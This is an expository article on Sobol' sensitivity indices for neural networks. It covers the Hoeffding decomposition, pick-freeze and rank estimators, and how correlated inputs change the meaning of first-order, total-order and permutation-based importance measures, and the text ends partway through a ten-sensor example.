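# Sobol' indices for neural networks with strongly correlated inputs

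## Sobol' indices when a network's inputs are independent

Sobol' indices divide the variance of a model's output among the model's inputs. An index of 0.4 for one input means that input alone accounts for 40% of the output's variance. The indices belong to global sensitivity analysis, which studies how variation in a model's inputs affects its output across the inputs' whole range. A local analysis instead takes the derivative of the output at one input point. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, describes the global indices as a tool for studying the model rather than one particular solution of it.

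The classical theory assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Real data rarely meet that condition, because neighbouring pixels of a photograph resemble each other, for example, and income tends to rise with age. The independent case still matters because it defines what the indices mean. Researchers who extend them to dependent inputs check that their version reduces to the classical indices when the inputs are independent.

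Splitting variance is an older idea than Sobol' indices. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, traces it to the analysis of variance (ANOVA) that R. A. Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie published in 1923 for experiments on a finite grid of conditions, and credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending it to general functions in 1948. That year, Hoeffding studied averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. The date of the extension is not quite settled, because Fisher and van Zwet (2005), in the biographical memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, place the decomposition of an arbitrary function in an unpublished paper of 1961.

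Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a decomposition theorem of the same kind and proposed a random-sampling algorithm for measuring sensitivity to any group of inputs. Most authors cite the 1993 English translation. Sobol' later called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the main breakthrough. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, added the total-order index, which includes an input's interactions with other inputs as well as its individual effect.

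### The network as a fixed function

With its weights fixed and any internal randomness switched off, a trained network always returns the same output for the same input, so it is a function Y = f(X) of an input vector X = (X_1, …, X_d). The analysis needs nothing from inside the network. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) treats f as a black box that an analyst can query at any point.

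All the randomness comes from the inputs. The analyst chooses a distribution and draws X from it, which makes Y a random variable with a mean and a variance. Y has to be a single number, such as the probability the network assigns to one class. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also allows an error measure such as the mean squared error. The choice matters because an input that strongly affects the prediction may have little effect on the size of the error.

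The variance attributed to input i is the part of the variance in Y that one could predict from X_i alone. The prediction with the least mean squared error is the conditional expectation E[Y|X_i]. The more this prediction varies with X_i, the more of the variance in Y the input accounts for, and if the prediction is constant, X_i alone accounts for none of it.

When the inputs are independent, Sobol' indices also have a causal interpretation. If an analyst sets X_i to x and draws the other inputs as before, the average output equals E[Y|X_i = x], because observing X_i = x would not change the distribution of the other inputs. This is why *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) can describe Sobol' indices as the proportion of output variance "caused by" a subset of features. "Caused by" refers here to causes of the network's output, not to causes in the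 world that the network models.

### The Hoeffding decomposition

Suppose that the inputs are mutually independent and that Y has a finite variance. The function then splits into 2^d terms, one for each subset of the inputs:

f(X) = f_0 + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…d(X_1, …, X_d)

Here f_0 is a constant, the first sum runs over single inputs, the second over pairs, and so on. Many such splittings exist, but in only one does every term except f_0 average to zero over each of its own inputs while the other inputs stay fixed. This is the Hoeffding decomposition, also known as the functional ANOVA.

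Its terms come out one after another, starting from the smallest subsets:

f_0 = E[Y]

f_i = E[Y|X_i] − f_0

f_ij = E[Y|X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f_0

For any larger set u, one takes the conditional expectation of Y given the inputs in u and subtracts the terms of all its smaller subsets. Substituting each line into the next gives a direct formula with alternating signs, which Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, state as the classical result:

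f_u = Σ (−1)^(|u|−|v|) E[Y|X_v], summed over all subsets v of u

where |u| is the number of inputs in u. For a pair this is E[Y|X_i, X_j] − E[Y|X_i] − E[Y|X_j] + E[Y].

The pair also shows where independence is needed. When f_12 is averaged over X_2 with X_1 fixed, E[Y|X_1, X_2] becomes E[Y|X_1], which equals f_0 + f_1. Subtracting f_1 and f_0 then leaves zero, provided that f_2(X_2) also averages to zero. It does so only because X_2 has the same distribution whatever value X_1 takes. Owen extends the argument to larger sets by induction on their size.

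This property implies that the terms are uncorrelated. If u and v are different subsets, one of them contains an input that the other lacks, say input i, which is in u but not in v. Averaging the product f_u f_v over X_i with all the other inputs held fixed gives zero, because f_v does not change and f_u averages to zero. Averaging over the remaining inputs then gives E[f_u f_v] = 0.

The variance identity is now a short step. Move f_0 to the left-hand side, square both sides and take expectations. The right-hand side consists of the squares E[f_u²] and the cross terms E[f_u f_v], and every cross term is zero:

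Var(Y) = Σ Var(f_u), summed over all non-empty subsets u

This is Pythagoras' theorem for 2^d − 1 mutually perpendicular terms. No covariance is left over for anyone to allocate.

### First-order, closed, interaction and total-order indices

Dividing the identity by Var(Y) turns each variance into a share. The first-order index of input i is the share of its single-input term:

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

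The first-order Sobol' index of X_i equals the average fraction of output variance that would disappear if one learned the exact value of X_i. An analyst deciding which input to measure more precisely would rank the inputs by this index.

The closed index does the same for a set u of inputs. It is Var(E[Y|X_u]) / Var(Y), the share predictable from the whole set, and it contains the terms of u together with those of all its subsets. The interaction index of a pair is what remains of the pair's closed index after one removes the two first-order indices:

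S_ij = closed index of {i, j} − S_i − S_j

With three inputs the pairs overlap, and subtraction alone removes too much. Owen writes out the correct combination:

S_123 = closed{1,2,3} − closed{1,2} − closed{1,3} − closed{2,3} + S_1 + S_2 + S_3

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the general rule that the Sobol' index of a set u is the sum of the closed indices of all subsets v of u, each multiplied by (−1)^(|u|−|v|). Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, print a version that subtracts the closed index of every smaller subset, which is correct for pairs but wrong for three or more inputs. For Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 with equal variances, each input has a closed index of 1/3 and each pair has one of 2/3. The printed version gives a three-way index of 1 − 2 − 1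 = −2, even though the function has no interactions. The alternating signs give the correct value, 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The total-order index approaches an input from the other end:

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs but i)] / Var(Y)

The total index T_i of input i is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. When the inputs are independent, it equals 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs, so it is the sum of all the terms that involve input i. With three inputs, T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123.

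A model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 first-order and interaction indices, or 1,023 for ten inputs. Most analysts report only the first-order index S_i and the total index T_i for each input. The difference T_i − S_i is the share of output variance due to interactions between input i and the other inputs.

### Two worked examples

Let Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, with X_1 and X_2 independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The mean of Y is 0. Given X_1, both X_2 and X_1X_2 average to zero, which leaves E[Y|X_1] = X_1. In the same way E[Y|X_2] = X_2. The pair term is the remainder, X_1X_2. Each of the three terms has variance 1, so Var(Y) = 3 and

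S_1 = S_2 = S_12 = 1/3

T_1 = T_2 = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

The definition of T_1 gives the same answer. For a fixed X_2, the output is X_2 + (1 + X_2)X_1, which has variance (1 + X_2)². The average of this variance over X_2 is 1 + 1 = 2, and dividing by the output's total variance, 3, gives T_1 = 2/3.

The total-order indices add up to 4/3 rather than 1 because each one includes the full interaction between the two inputs. Owen shows that the sum of all T_i equals the function's mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs per term, weighted by each term's variance. A purely additive function has a mean dimension of 1.

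These values depend on the input distribution as well as the function. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) makes the general point that the decomposition is unique only once the inputs have a unique distribution, and that analysts in the environmental and climate sciences cannot always settle on one. In the example, the indices can change greatly even if the function, the independence and the variances stay the same. If the mean of both inputs shifts to m, the single-input terms become (1 + m)(X_1 − m) and (1 + m)(X_2 − m), while the pair term (X_1 − m)(X_2 − m) keeps its variance of 1.

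| Mean of both inputs | S_1 = S_2 | S_12 | T_1 = T_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

When the inputs have a mean of −1, their interaction accounts for all of the variance in Y, and neither input explains any of it alone. At a mean of 1, the interaction accounts for only a ninth. A Sobol' index reported for a network without the input distribution is therefore incomplete, even when the inputs are independent.

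Sobol′ works through a larger example, a product of eight factors that each depend on a different uniformly distributed input. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six range only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two strong inputs and 0.021 for each of the six weak ones. Together they account for about 78% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from the interaction between the two strong inputs, which has an index of 0.110. Each interaction between two weak inputs has an index of 0.0004.

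### What independence guarantees

Four properties follow from the variance identity, and they are the reason why the indices are easy to read:

- No index is negative. Each is a variance divided by a variance.
- The first-order and interaction indices of all orders sum to 1. They are shares of a whole, with nothing missing and nothing counted twice.
- S_i never exceeds T_i, and both lie between 0 and 1. The total-order index is the first-order index plus other terms that cannot be negative.
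- T_i is zero exactly when the output does not depend on input i. If T_i is zero, then for practically every setting of the other inputs the output stays constant while X_i runs through its whole distribution.

The last property requires the total-order index, because a first-order index can be zero even when the output depends on the input. In the top row of the table, S_1 = 0, yet X_1 is involved in all of the variance. "Does not depend" covers only the values that the chosen distribution can produce. A network may respond strongly to an input outside that range without any effect on T_i.

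If the total-order index T_i is small, fixing input i will probably cause little error. Sobol′ measures this error as the mean squared error from fixing the input at one randomly chosen value, divided by Var(Y). He proves that it is never below T_i and that it is below 3T_i with probability at least one half. In the eight-factor example, a weak input has a total-order index of about 0.041, so the error from fixing it has at least an even chance of being below about 0.12. Similarly, if a simplified model keeps only the terms up to some order, its relative error is 1 minus the sum of the indices of those terms. Dropping the product from Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2 gives a relative error of exactly one third.

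*InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on additive models in machine learning, describes each share as the variance uniquely attributable to a set of features. This uniqueness depends on the terms being uncorrelated. When the inputs are dependent, the indices still exist but lose some of their properties, according to *Sensitivity analysis using Sobol’ indices* from OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis.

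### Dependence is not interaction

Statistical dependence between two inputs is unrelated to interaction, where the effect of one input on the output depends on the value of the other, though everyday language uses the same words for both. Correlation is the linear kind of dependence. Suppose a network predicts the price of a flat by adding a multiple of its floor area to a multiple of its number of rooms. Large flats have more rooms, so the inputs are strongly correlated, but they don't interact, because one more room adds the same amount to the predicted price whatever the floor area. Replacing the data with flats whose area and room count vary independently would remove the dependence without changing the network's weights.

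Interaction is the part of the function that no sum of functions of fewer inputs can reproduce. Sobol′ gives the example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If both first-order indices are much smaller than the interaction index, this indicates that compounds containing both elements play an important role. The two amounts can be independent and still interact, because the effect of adding a little more of one element depends on how much of the other is present.

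When the inputs are independent, an interaction index can be above zero only because of interaction effects that the model's structure induces. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) therefore interprets the higher-order indices as the share of variance due to these effects. In the flat-price network, S_12 would be zero if area and room count were independent, because the closed index of the pair would equal the sum of the two first-order indices. When the inputs are correlated, the form of the function no longer guarantees this equality.

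## How the indices are estimated and where independence is assumed

The definition of S_i contains an average inside a variance, so a direct calculation needs two nested loops. The outer loop steps through many values of X_i, and for each one the inner loop runs the network many times with different values of the other inputs to obtain E[Y|X_i]. With 1,000 values in each loop, that takes a million runs per input. The usual alternative is pick-freeze, which swaps one input between two samples and compares the outputs. It goes back to the random-sampling algorithm that Sobol' proposed in 1990.

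### Pick-freeze step by step

For a network with d inputs and a sample size of N, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw two matrices, A and B, with N rows and d columns each. Every row is one input vector, and the rows of B are independent of the rows of A.
2. For each input i, make a hybrid matrix H_i by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the network on every row of A, of B and of the d hybrid matrices. This takes N(d + 2) runs.
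4. Compare the outputs row by row.

Let a, b and h be matching rows of A, B and H_i. Rows a and h agree on every input except i, while b and h agree only on input i. Jansen's formulas, from 1999, use both comparisons:

T_i ≈ average of (f(a) − f(h))² / (2 Var(Y))

S_i ≈ 1 − average of (f(b) − f(h))² / (2 Var(Y))

The formula for T_i works because f(a) and f(h) are two independent draws of the output with all inputs but i held fixed. Half the mean squared difference between two such draws is their variance, and averaging over the rows gives E[Var(Y | all inputs but i)].

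For S_i, half the mean squared difference between f(b) and f(h) equals Var(Y) minus their covariance, and this covariance equals Var(E[Y|X_i]). *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) contains a short proof. The two outputs have the same distribution, so their covariance is E[f(b)f(h)] − E[Y]². They are also independent given X_i, so E[f(b)f(h)] equals the mean of E[Y|X_i]².

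In the earlier example, Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2 with independent standard normal inputs. If a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 2), the hybrid row for input 1 is h = (−1, 0). The outputs are f(a) = 1, f(b) = −1 and f(h) = −1, so this row adds (f(a) − f(h))² = 4 to the average for T_1 and (f(b) − f(h))² = 0 to the average for S_1. Over many rows, both averages approach 4. Since Var(Y) = 3, the formulas give T_1 = 4/6 = 2/3 and S_1 = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3, as before.

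The number of model runs grows with the number of inputs. Ten inputs and 1,000 rows take 12,000 runs. An analyst who wants only the first-order indices can skip the runs on A, but Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* that a model with 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs still leaves only ten rows per index. For image networks, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, reduce the number of runs by applying Jansen's estimator to masks over image regions.

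### The step that assumes independence

Both formulas require a hybrid row to have the same distribution as an original row. Step 2 combines the value of X_i from B with the other inputs from A. The hybrid row meets this requirement when the inputs are independent, because X_i has the same distribution whatever the other inputs are. When the inputs are dependent, the hybrid row may be a combination that the joint distribution rarely or never produces. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) also attributes the problem to drawing the new value independently.

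Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) write in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that the most widely used estimators "cannot process dependent data". A program will still accept such data and return numbers without an error message. What those numbers estimate depends on how the analyst filled A and B.

If the analyst samples each input separately from its marginal distribution, then A, B and the hybrids all follow the product of the marginals, and the formulas are correct for that distribution. The results are Sobol' indices that are non-negative and sum to one over all orders, but they describe the network on artificial data in which the inputs are independent. Even Var(Y) is the variance under the product distribution.

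If the rows of A and B come from a real data set, the original rows follow the joint distribution but the hybrids do not. Jansen's formula for T_i then converges to a different quantity, the shuffled total index:

shuffled T_i = E[(f(X_i′, X_−i) − f(X))²] / (2 Var(Y))

Here X_−i is all inputs except i, and X_i′ is a new value of input i drawn from its marginal distribution. Hahn and colleagues apply this design to neural networks by replacing an input's value in one data row with its value in another row chosen at random, so they need not assume an input distribution. Their estimates are total-order indices if the inputs are independent, and shuffled total indices otherwise.

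### Drawing the new value from the conditional distribution

To estimate T_i itself on dependent data, the analyst has to draw the new X_i conditional on the other inputs in the same row. The hybrid row is then a possible draw from the joint distribution, and half the mean squared difference again equals E[Var(Y | all inputs but i)]. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) credits this form to Jansen and to Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni (2012).

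The two kinds of draw can give very different results. Let Y = X_1 + X_2, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, so Var(Y) = 3.8. The variance of X_1 given X_2 is only 0.19, so a conditional draw gives T_1 = 0.19/3.8 = 0.05. A shuffled draw lets X_1 vary over its full variance of 1 and gives 1/3.8 = 0.26.

Analysts seldom know the conditional distribution, and estimating it from a limited sample is hard. Borgonovo and colleagues approximate it with a restricted shuffle. They map each input to a standard normal scale, predict input i from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors between rows. They then add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and undo the mapping to get the new values. The method is exact if the inputs are jointly normal after the mapping, that is, if they have a Gaussian copula. In a test with two uniform inputs and a correlation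 of 0.95, shuffling the prediction errors without the mapping still produced some points outside the range of the data.

The shuffled index is zero only if changing input i alone never changes the output, for any combination of the other inputs that occurs in the data. T_i is also zero when the other inputs determine X_i exactly, even if the network relies heavily on it. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) prove in *MDA for random forests* that if the joint density is positive over the whole range of the inputs, T_i and the corresponding index for an unconditional redraw are zero for the same inputs. So with strong but imperfect correlation, T_i for an input the network uses is tiny but not zero, and a finite sample may not be enough to tell it from zero.

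A network can depend on an input whose shuffled index is zero, because shuffling one input at a time leaves the dependence among the others intact. For example, the function X_2 + X_1(X_2 − X_3) depends on X_1 only when X_2 and X_3 differ. If they are equal in every row of the data, shuffling X_1 does not change the output, so its index is zero.

### Two networks that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose X_1 and X_2 are always equal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One network computes X_1 and another computes 10X_1 − 9X_2. They give the same output on every possible data point, so their training and test errors are the same.

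Any index that depends only on the joint distribution must also be the same for both networks. Each input alone predicts the output perfectly, so both first-order indices are 1. Both total-order indices are 0 because each input is redundant once the other is known. More data would not help, because these values are exact.

| Index (input 1, input 2) | Network X_1 | Network 10X_1 − 9X_2 |
|---|---|---|
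| First-order, joint distribution | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Total-order, joint distribution | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First-order and total-order, product distribution | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Shuffled total index | 1, 0 | 100, 81 |

Under the product distribution, 10X_1 − 9X_2 has variance 100 + 81 = 181, and the inputs' shares are 100/181 and 81/181. The shuffled total indices have the same numerators, but their denominator is the variance on real data, which is 1, so they equal 100 and 81 and are clearly not shares. Hahn and colleagues warn that the sum of shuffled indices is no longer the mean dimension, and here that sum is 181 for a function with no interactions.

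Jansen's first-order formula is even less accurate on real rows. For 10X_1 − 9X_2, it returns −80 for input 1 and −99 for input 2, but the correct value is 1 for both. A large negative estimate is a useful warning that the rows are dependent, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they are independent. For the network X_1, the formula returns plausible values of 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, although the true S_2 is 1.

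The missing information is what happens when X_1 and X_2 differ. *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses a decorrelated importance measure, defined as the importance a feature would have if it were independent of the others. When the correlation is perfect, this measure is still meaningful, but the data do not identify it, and any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. That conclusion concerns an unknown relationship that can be learned only from data, but an analyst can run a trained network on any input. At X_1 = 1 and X_2 = 0, one network returns 1 and the other returns 10.

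The problem can also arise when the correlation is imperfect. At a correlation of 0.999, the outputs of the two networks differ by 9(X_1 − X_2), which has a variance of about 0.16. A difference this small could be hard to detect in noisy training data.

### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

The two networks can be told apart only by running them on unrealistic inputs, which some statisticians object to. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, later revised with Zhou), Hooker and Mentch argue that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. If a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy status, shuffling one of them means the model must make predictions about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

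Permutation importance is the increase in a model's prediction error from shuffling one column of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, it equals twice the shuffled total index before division by Var(Y). If the column's values are instead drawn conditionally on the other inputs, it equals twice T_i before division by Var(Y).

Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a linear equation with ten features and almost no noise. The first five features had equal coefficients of 1, and only the first two were correlated. They trained random forests and small neural networks (20 hidden units) on 2,000 data points at a time and averaged the importance ranks from shuffling over repeated simulations. With independent features, both models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, they ranked the two correlated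 features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order throughout. The error therefore arose only when a flexible model had to extrapolate, and not from shuffling alone.

In a simpler test with two correlated features, only one of which mattered, they trained 100 neural networks. The networks' predictions differed much more away from the data than near it. A shuffled index for one trained network may therefore partly reflect chance variation in its training, and could change if the network were retrained on the same data.

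Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the unconditional draw. They discuss Shapley values, which also require a rule for dropping a feature, and trace the disagreement to a confusion between observing a feature's value and intervening on it. In their view, dropping a feature calls for unconditional expectations, and attempts to improve on these with conditional ones are flawed. The same reasoning applies to the shuffled total index, because finding out what the function does when only X_1 changes requires changing X_1 and holding X_2 fixed. If the inputs are readings from two sensors that normally agree, a one-unit error in the first shifts the output of 10X_1 − 9X_2 by ten units, and the joint-distribution indices do not reflect this.

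Hooker and Mentch judge the importance ranks against the coefficients of the equation that generated the data. Their simulations therefore show that shuffling a flexible model's inputs can mislead people about the world, not that it misdescribes the model, which does respond that way to those inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose that importance should not depend on the correlation between a feature and the rest. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the related point that whether this is desirable depends on what one wants importance to capture. For a fixed network, the practical question is whether it could ever receive the unrealistic combinations. Two sensors can give conflicting readings, but the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit will always match unless the data processing is faulty.

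Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional draws, or removing or shuffling a feature and then training a new model. These methods agree in their simulations, but all of them lower the scores of correlated features. For example, in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Retraining also tests whether some model could predict well without the feature, not whether the existing network uses it.

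### What permutation importance converges to

Bénard and colleagues worked out what permutation importance measures in random forests when the features are dependent. The main software packages use three different definitions. For two of them, the authors proved that the result converges, as the sample grows, to the mean squared difference between f(X) and f(X_i′, X_−i), where f is the true regression function that the forest learns. Once the other inputs are known, X_i and X_i′ are independent of each other, so this quantity splits into two conditional variances and a squared difference between two conditional means:

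limit = Var(Y) T_i + Var(Y) M_i + D_i

The marginal total index M_i is the average variance of the output when input i varies over its own distribution and the others stay fixed, divided by Var(Y). D_i measures how far shuffling shifts the average output for given values of the other inputs. It is zero under independence, grows with dependence, and has no clear interpretation as a measure of importance. The third software definition converges to Var(Y) T_i + D_i, without the middle term. Different packages can therefore rank the same features differently even with unlimited data.

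For Y = X_1 + X_2, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, the three terms for X_1 are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. They add up to 2, the same as without correlation, because D_i increases by as much as T_i decreases. This agrees with *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which derives that collinearity does not affect permutation importance, but that the importance score from retraining without a feature is lower if correlated features carry the same information.

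The cancellation depends on the function being additive. For Y = X_1X_2 and the same inputs, the terms are 0.19, 1 and 2.43. They sum to a permutation importance of 3.62, compared with 2 without correlation. Correlation also raises the output's variance, from 1 to 1.81. It is impossible to tell from the permutation importance alone how much of it comes from T_i.

Bénard and colleagues conclude that T_i is the right target for choosing a small set of predictive features, since only one of two near-duplicates needs to stay. They replace permutation importance with the Sobol-MDA, an algorithm that ignores a forest's splits on feature i and recomputes the predictions from the training data. It converges to T_i even when features are dependent and interact, but it relies on decision-tree structure and does not carry over to neural networks. Their convergence proofs for permutation importance assume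 a joint density that stays above a positive minimum across the whole range of the features. Strongly dependent data can violate this assumption, and the forest then has to predict where it has no training examples, as Hooker and Mentch describe.

### Estimates from one existing sample

Another family of estimators uses a single sample of inputs and outputs and needs no hybrid rows. The sample may be an ordinary data set with the network's prediction added to each row.

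The rank estimator of Gamboa and colleagues builds on a correlation coefficient by Chatterjee. To estimate S_i, the analyst sorts the rows by X_i and multiplies each output by the next row's output. The average of these products, minus the squared mean output, estimates Var(E[Y|X_i]), and dividing by the output variance gives the estimate of S_i. Neighbouring rows have almost the same X_i but otherwise unrelated values, so the next row serves as the hybrid row in pick-freeze. One sample yields the first-order indices of all d inputs. In a test on a standard function with six independent inputs and 700 runs, the mean squared error for S_1 was 0.0010, compared with 0.0096 for pick-freeze.

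Gamboa and colleagues assume independent inputs, as most of this literature does, but the first-order estimator does not need that assumption. In *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026) prove that it converges for an output of the form Y = g(X_i, ε), where the noise ε is independent of X_i. They show in an appendix that any pair of random variables can be written this way, with a suitable g and a constructed ε. The estimate therefore converges to S_i under the joint distribution even when the other inputs are correlated with X_i. The theorem requires a bounded output and an input with a continuous distribution, so it does not cover pixel values with 256 levels. The estimator also has a finite-sample bias, which disappears fast enough if E[Y|X_i] is not too irregular a function of X_i.

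Refinements of the method still concern first-order indices. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (2023) reduces the estimator's variance by combining comparisons with neighbours at several distances. Estimating the closed index of a set of inputs requires neighbours that are close in all of those inputs, and such neighbours become scarce as the set grows. According to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023), the errors of nearest-neighbour estimators shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, for n rows, only for sets of up to three inputs. The same paper proves a central limit theorem for sets of any size using a kernel method, which averages over nearby points with weights that can be negative.

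A newer nearest-neighbour method, in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026), also estimates a pair interaction. With 1,000 rows, its estimates were close to the true values across a range of models. The inputs in that test were mutually independent, so the test offers little evidence of the method's accuracy on correlated data.

The total-order index is the hardest to estimate from an existing sample. Even with dependent inputs, T_i equals 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs, so a neighbour method has to match rows on d − 1 inputs. The bias of this approach grows with the number of conditioning inputs, which Chhaibi and colleagues describe as a major drawback. Alternatively, one can train a second model to predict the network's output from all inputs except i. For the best possible predictor, the mean squared error divided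 by Var(Y) is exactly T_i. A weaker model has a larger error and so overestimates T_i.

None of these single-sample methods can distinguish the network X_1 from the network 10X_1 − 9X_2, because both give the same outputs on the sampled inputs. To tell such networks apart, an analyst has to run them on input combinations that the data do not contain.

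## First-order and total-order indices when inputs are correlated

With a suitable estimator and enough data, an analyst can estimate S_i and T_i under the joint distribution. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, summarize the usual view that when the inputs are dependent, Sobol' indices can no longer be read as the percentage of variance that each input explains. This is correct if the percentages are meant to be parts of a whole, but each index still has an exact meaning on its own.

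### Why both definitions survive

The law of total variance holds for any set u of inputs, dependent or not:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X_u]) + E[Var(Y|X_u)]

The first term is the variance of the best prediction of Y from X_u, and the second is the mean squared error of that prediction. Neither can be negative, so each lies between 0 and Var(Y). If u contains only input i, the first term divided by Var(Y) is S_i. If u contains every input except i, the second term divided by Var(Y) is T_i.

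S_i therefore measures how much of the output one could predict from input i alone, and T_i measures how much predictive accuracy one would lose without it. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call the total-order index under dependence a "conditional deletion loss". Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, prove that the total index of any group of inputs is the relative squared error of the best approximation to the function from the other inputs alone.

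This approximation can be any function of the remaining inputs, so the network itself might do much worse if an analyst blanked out input i.

When inputs are independent, the first-order and total-order indices are sums of the same uncorrelated terms. This relationship no longer holds when inputs are dependent, and much of the variance predictable from X_1 may also be predictable from X_2. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, therefore describe the information in the indices as redundant.

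### The sum of two correlated inputs

Let Y = X_1 + X_2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The output variance is 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r). If X_1 is known, the best prediction of X_2 is rX_1, so

E[Y|X_1] = (1 + r)X_1

This has variance (1 + r)², and dividing by 2(1 + r) gives S_1 = (1 + r)/2. For the total-order index, X_2 is known and only X_1 is uncertain. The variance of X_1 given X_2 is 1 − r², and dividing by 2(1 + r) gives T_1 = (1 − r)/2. By symmetry, X_2 has the same indices.

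| Correlation r | S_1 = S_2 | T_1 = T_2 | Sum of S_i | Sum of T_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

At r = 0.9, each input alone accounts for 95% of the output variance, so the first-order indices sum to 1.9. Once one input is known, the other adds only 5%, so each total-order index is 0.05. These values are consistent because with two inputs T_1 is always 1 − S_2.

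At r = −0.9, the first-order and total-order indices swap values. The inputs nearly cancel, so the output variance is only 0.2. Learning that X_1 = 1 lowers the expected value of X_2 to −0.9, so the expected output is only 0.1. Predicting the small output that remains requires knowing both inputs.

Negative correlation is more dangerous for an analyst who does not know that the inputs are dependent. At r = 0.9, the first-order index exceeds the total-order index, which is impossible with independent inputs and is therefore an obvious warning. At r = −0.9, S_i = 0.05 and T_i = 0.95, which independent inputs could also produce. Under independence, these values would mean that 90% of the variance comes from an interaction, but this function is a sum with no interaction term.

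The sign of the correlation alone does not determine which index is larger. If the standard deviations are σ_1 and σ_2, the formulas of Iooss and Prieur become

S_1 = (σ_1 + rσ_2)² / Var(Y)

T_1 = σ_1²(1 − r²) / Var(Y)

With σ_1 = 1 and σ_2 = 2, S_i exceeds T_i for every positive correlation and for every correlation below −0.8. At r = −0.5, S_1 is zero and T_1 is 0.25. S_1 is zero because each unit increase in X_1 comes with an average decrease of one unit in X_2, so the expected sum given X_1 does not depend on X_1. If the inputs were independent, an additive function could have S_1 = 0 only if it did not depend on X_1.

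### An input that the function does not use

Now let Y = X_1, again with standard normal inputs and correlation r. The function ignores X_2, but X_2 still helps to predict the output because it is correlated with X_1. The best prediction from X_2 is rX_2, which has variance r². Iooss and Prieur derive all four indices:

S_1 = 1, T_1 = 1 − r²

S_2 = r², T_2 = 0

At r = 0.9, X_2 has a first-order index of 0.81 even though the function does not use it, while X_1, the only input the function uses, has a total-order index of 0.19. Ranking the inputs by S_i would place X_2 close behind X_1. Ranking them by T_i gives the correct order here, but T_1 greatly understates how much the function relies on X_1.

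If a function ignores input i, the total-order index T_i is zero, however strong the correlations, so a clearly positive T_i is good evidence that the function uses input i. A positive first-order index S_i is such evidence only if the inputs are independent. Iooss and Prieur point out that if T_i is zero and S_i is positive, input i must be correlated with the other inputs.

### Why near-duplicates can all have a total-order index near zero

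Suppose that a network adds the readings of ten sensors in the same room. Each reading is standard normal, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The indices of each sensor are

S_i = (1 + 9r)/10 = 0.91

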